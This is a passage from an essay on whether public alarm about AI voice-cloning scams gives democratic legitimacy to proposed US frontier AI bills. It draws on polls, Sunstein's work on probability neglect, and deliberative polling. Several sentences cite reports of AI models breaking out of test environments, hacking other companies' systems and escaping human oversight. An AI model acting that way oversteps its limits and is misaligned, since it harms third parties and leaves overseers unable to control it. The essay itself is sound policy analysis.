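The problem is that the first and third premises are about different people. Only victims can testify to AI fraud, and few people believe they have lost money to it. AI fraud is widely felt only if we also count people who fear it but have no experience of it to testify about. Most British adults fear becoming the target of a deepfake fraud.

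One way to repair the argument is to drop the word "widely". Democracies also punish kidnapping, which very few people experience, because it is so serious. But the case for AI rules would then depend on how much damage AI fraud does and whether the rules would reduce it. Those are questions of output legitimacy, and they can't be answered by pointing to large majorities in polls.

### What victims know

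The philosopher John Dewey wrote in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) that the person wearing a shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. Scam victims know how the caller pressured them, how long the bank took to answer and what the loss did to their family. Officials would struggle to learn this without hearing from them. But victims often can't tell whether AI was involved, and they have no special knowledge of whether a label, a licence or a call filter would have stopped the fraud.

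People can also report only the harms they notice. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 93% of the UK public had heard of driverless cars, but only 18% had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits. Someone who loses a benefit because of a faulty assessment may never find out that AI played a part. If governments regulated AI according to complaints, they would probably do too much about obvious harms and too little about hidden ones.

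It is debatable whether a mistake about the cause should weaken a victim's claim. Suppose a man wants the government to license voice cloning because he believes a fraudster cloned his daughter's voice, but the caller was a good mimic. One view is that his preference counts as it stands, since officials could otherwise dismiss any demand by calling it misinformed. The political theorist Robert Dahl was more demanding. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), he made "enlightened understanding" one of the criteria of a democratic process, meaning that citizens must have adequate opportunities to discover what would serve their interests. On Dahl's view, the government shouldn't ignore the man, but it should help him find out what happened before treating his preference as a mandate.

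### Vivid crimes and dull ones

Cass Sunstein, who helped develop the theory of availability cascades, raises another objection to letting public alarm set priorities. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), he argues that strong emotions make people focus on how bad an outcome would be and overlook how likely it is. He cites an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people how much they would pay to avoid various risks. The table shows the median answers.

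| | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| A painful but harmless electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People would pay 18 times as much to avoid a near-certain loss of money as to avoid an unlikely one. For an electric shock, they would pay less than one and a half times as much to avoid a near-certain one as an unlikely one. AI fraud is a loss of money, but a call in a child's terrified voice is more like the shock. People may therefore demand much the same protection from such calls whether they are common or very rare.

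Support born of AI scams could distort policy. The FBI linked only about 4% of reported internet crime losses in 2025 to AI. The true share may be much higher, but losing money to a conventional fraud does a victim just as much financial harm. Freezing suspicious transfers faster would help both kinds of victim, but it is much less newsworthy than a cloned voice.

Sunstein would give experts and cost-benefit analysis more influence over which risks governments tackle. Dan Kahan, Paul Slovic and colleagues objected in *Fear of Democracy* (2006), a review of his work, that disagreements about risk often reflect people's values rather than mistakes. A parent can reasonably think that a scam that fakes a plea from their child is worse than an ordinary fraud of the same amount, and nobody could refute that judgment with data on financial losses.

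Experts and companies also have biases and interests. Researchers who have spent their careers on catastrophic risks may pay too little attention to fraud, and fraud specialists may make the opposite mistake. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation for their own benefit, for example to keep out competitors. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, wrote that he was glad the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation". These companies may be sincerely worried, but they can also afford a costly approval process more easily than a start-up can.

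### When people ask for a ban

Even people who understand a harm well may support broader restrictions than it requires. Reading about fake campaign videos made Americans more likely to support a halt to all powerful AI systems, though a rule on fake videos would have addressed that problem.

Jungherr and colleagues suggest that election campaigns provide "exemplars", well-known cases that people use to judge a whole technology. One example is Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Accounts of its role there and in the Brexit referendum added to demands for stricter oversight of digital platforms. A notorious voice-cloning case could affect opinion about AI in the same way. For elections, Jungherr and colleagues recommend rules that separate harmful uses from beneficial ones instead of a general ban.

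Some politicians propose bans. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes legislation that would permanently outlaw artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. There may be good reasons for such a ban, but voice cloning isn't one of them, because the cloning tools that fraudsters use are nowhere near superintelligent and a ban on superintelligence alone would leave them on the market.

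But the public is more discriminating than this objection implies. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, respondents on balance saw more benefit than cause for concern in AI that assesses cancer risk, but not in driverless cars. They also had specific worries about uses they liked, with 64% concerned that doctors would rely too much on AI when looking for cancer. Almost all the daily AI users in Third Way's survey wanted some regulation, so demand for rules is not confined to people who dislike the technology. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between a ban and rules for safe deployment, most preferred the rules, so some of the apparent demand for bans may come from questions that offer no milder option.

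### The American bills on frontier models

The main US AI bills of late 2026 deal with frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI systems, and have little to do with fraud. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of these bills, none of which is law. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

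| Bill | Status in early December 2026 | What it would mean for developers |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | July version referred to committee; sponsor has since revised it | Independent organisations check their safety work, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December | They need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators work inside the companies, and models must meet government safety standards |

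These bills would do little to stop a cloned-voice call. The July version of the first, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is about "catastrophic risk", which it defines narrowly. A fraud would normally count only if:

- a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations materially contributed to it
- the model committed the theft without meaningful human oversight
- a single incident caused more than $1 billion in losses, or killed or seriously injured more than 50 people

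The fraud against Arup was about a fortieth of that size. The AI-related losses in the FBI's 2025 report total nearly $893 million, which would fall short even if they had all come from one incident. At Gallup's median loss of $500, a single fraud would have to cheat more than two million households to qualify. A person also directs most scams, which would exclude them regardless of size. The definition would cover a billion-dollar fraud that a model ran by itself, but people who have received a cloned-voice call aren't complaining about that.

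The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This fits cases where a model breaks into another company's computers during a test, but it fits a fraudster's use of a cloning tool much less well, because the tool is doing what its user intended.

A much broader draft bill that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte published in June did cover fraud. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* lists a part called "AI Fraud Deterrence". It would have doubled the maximum fines for several kinds of fraud from $1 million to $2 million, with higher penalties for fraudsters who used AI, and added penalties for using AI to impersonate government officials. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that these provisions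 were gone from the bill the two representatives introduced in July. The provisions would have punished criminals rather than regulated developers, but they were the part of the draft that most obviously concerned scam victims.

### How the sponsors argue

The bills' sponsors mostly appeal to recent incidents and expert warnings. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs argues that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". She says Americans are rightly concerned about threats to public safety, infrastructure and national security, but neither she nor her two co-sponsors mention scams. In September, Schiff, who introduced the MONITOR Act, also cited expert warnings and developers losing control of AI agents. Representative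 Scott Peters, a sponsor of the July FRONTIER Act, made a more practical argument in a release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, calling for uniform standards instead of "a fifty-state patchwork".

Other appeals to public opinion are more direct. Trahan has urged Democrats to meet public demand for limits on AI before the 2028 election, according to Hashim and colleagues. The Republican representative Nathaniel Moran has urged his party to answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let America move fast. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, joined other organisations in a letter to the Senate that cited "rising public concern" about AI risks, though the letter focused mainly on catastrophic risks and AI models escaping human oversight.

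### Does a victim's support count as consent?

A woman who lost her savings to a scammer using a cloned voice may tell a pollster that the government should do more to regulate AI without ever having heard of the SAFE AI Act. Like nearly all voters, she has not consented to the law in the way a patient consents to surgery. In a representative democracy, voters tell politicians roughly what they want, leave the details to them and judge the results at the next election.

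Whether her answer counts as support for the bill depends on her reason for giving it. If she wants fewer fraudulent calls, the bill won't achieve that, and counting her as a supporter would be misleading. But she may have concluded from the scam that AI companies can't be trusted to police themselves. Jacobs makes the same argument, and the bill addresses that concern directly, even though it wouldn't have prevented the call.

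Polls on AI regulation rarely show such reasons, but an experiment could. Researchers could describe one of the bills to 2,000 people and tell a random half that it would probably not stop scams with cloned voices. If support were 68% among those who weren't told this and much lower among those who were, many people would have been backing the bill because they thought it would stop these scams. The margin of error for the difference would be about 4 percentage points.

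Advocates of the bills can probably point to a majority without counting anyone whom scams persuaded. Suppose that 4 points of the 68% support for a formal review of advanced models in the AI Policy Institute's poll came from news of AI deception, roughly what the campaign experiments would suggest if the effect lasted. Without those people, 64% would still have supported a review.

Advocates may fairly cite polls about the rules they propose, but it would be unfair to cite Gallup's finding that most adults want the government to do more to prevent scams as evidence of public support for testing frontier models. They may be tempted to do so because harms close to daily life seem to worry people more than talk of extinction. An advocate who uses a story about a cloned voice to win support for a frontier bill should add that the bill addresses a different problem.

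AI companies could misuse the same support in the opposite direction, by arguing that people are really worried about fraudsters, so Congress should raise the penalties for fraud and leave developers alone. But most voters in Third Way's survey also supported safety standards for the most powerful models, so the public evidently wants more than harsher penalties for fraud.

Combining popular and unpopular measures in one bill causes a similar problem. The June draft included penalties for fraud, but it would also have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years. Whatever its sponsors intended, anyone who backed the draft for its penalties would also have helped pass that restriction. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the July version blocked fewer state laws and left states' consumer protection powers intact. None of the three bills under consideration in December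 would override stronger state laws.

### When governments do not follow opinion

Half of UK respondents to the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey did not feel represented in decisions about AI. The institute warns that a wide gap between public expectations and government action could provoke a backlash, which would also deprive people of the technology's benefits.

However, feeling unrepresented does not prove that the government has ignored the public. People may feel this way because they dislike the governing party or have never heard of the relevant policy. Policy often differs from majority opinion on other subjects too. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared policy with majority opinion on 39 policies in the American states and found that the two matched only about half the time.

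The Swiss government more clearly went against what surveyed residents seemed to want. In 2025 it declined to pass a specific law on deepfakes. Two years earlier, support for regulating deepfakes had averaged 5.10 in a survey by Vogler and colleagues, about a point above the middle of the seven-point scale. For AI in general, the government decided in February 2025 to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and adapt existing laws sector by sector rather than adopt one broad law.

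In terms of input legitimacy, the decision looks unresponsive to the public, but the survey is weak evidence of a mandate. Its average also reflects support for self-regulation by companies, and respondents did not have to weigh a new law against existing ones. Fraud is already a crime in Switzerland, with or without a deepfake. If existing law protects victims well enough, the decision may have had output legitimacy even though it disappointed many people.

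Swiss citizens can also force a national vote on a constitutional amendment by collecting 100,000 signatures within 18 months. British and American voters have no equivalent power at the national level. A campaign and vote on deepfake rules would show how many people still want them after hearing the arguments on both sides.

### Does the demand survive discussion?

Most countries would need another way, such as a deliberative poll, to find out whether people still support a rule after learning about it and discussing it. In such a poll, researchers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced information, let them question experts and discuss the subject in small groups, then ask the same questions again. If support lasts, it is harder to dismiss as a reaction to a frightening story.

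Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta held a forum of this kind on AI chatbots in October 2023, with 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Majorities in each country concluded that chatbots may behave like humans as long as users know they are dealing with AI. But Meta makes chatbots, so it had an interest in the result, and the forum was not about fraud. No deliberative poll appears to have measured support for rules on AI scams before and after discussion.

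Deliberation has greatly changed opinions on other subjects. In September 2019, 523 American voters met for a long weekend to discuss immigration, the economy and other issues. Among the Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants return to their home countries before applying to live and work legally in the United States fell from 79% to 40%, according to James Fishkin and colleagues in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021). Support for a halt to AI could fall just as sharply once people had discussed its drawbacks, while support for a narrower rule on voice cloning might not fall at all.

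Information alone may have less effect. When Americans read a balanced article about disinformation, they became much less worried but no less supportive of restrictions. The Program for Public Consultation gave respondents a briefing and arguments on both sides before asking for their decision, and most favoured a ban on deepfakes in campaign advertisements. It did not ask for their view beforehand, so the briefing may have raised or lowered support.

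A citizens' assembly on AI fraud could apply Dewey's distinction. Victims would describe what happened to them, and specialists would explain which measures might have prevented it. Randomly chosen citizens would then decide between refunds, call blocking, rules for cloning tools and broader controls on AI. If 150 people took part and 30% of them changed their minds in either direction, the margin of error for the change in support would be about 9 percentage points. The organisers could therefore detect a large fall in support for a ban, but not a modest one.
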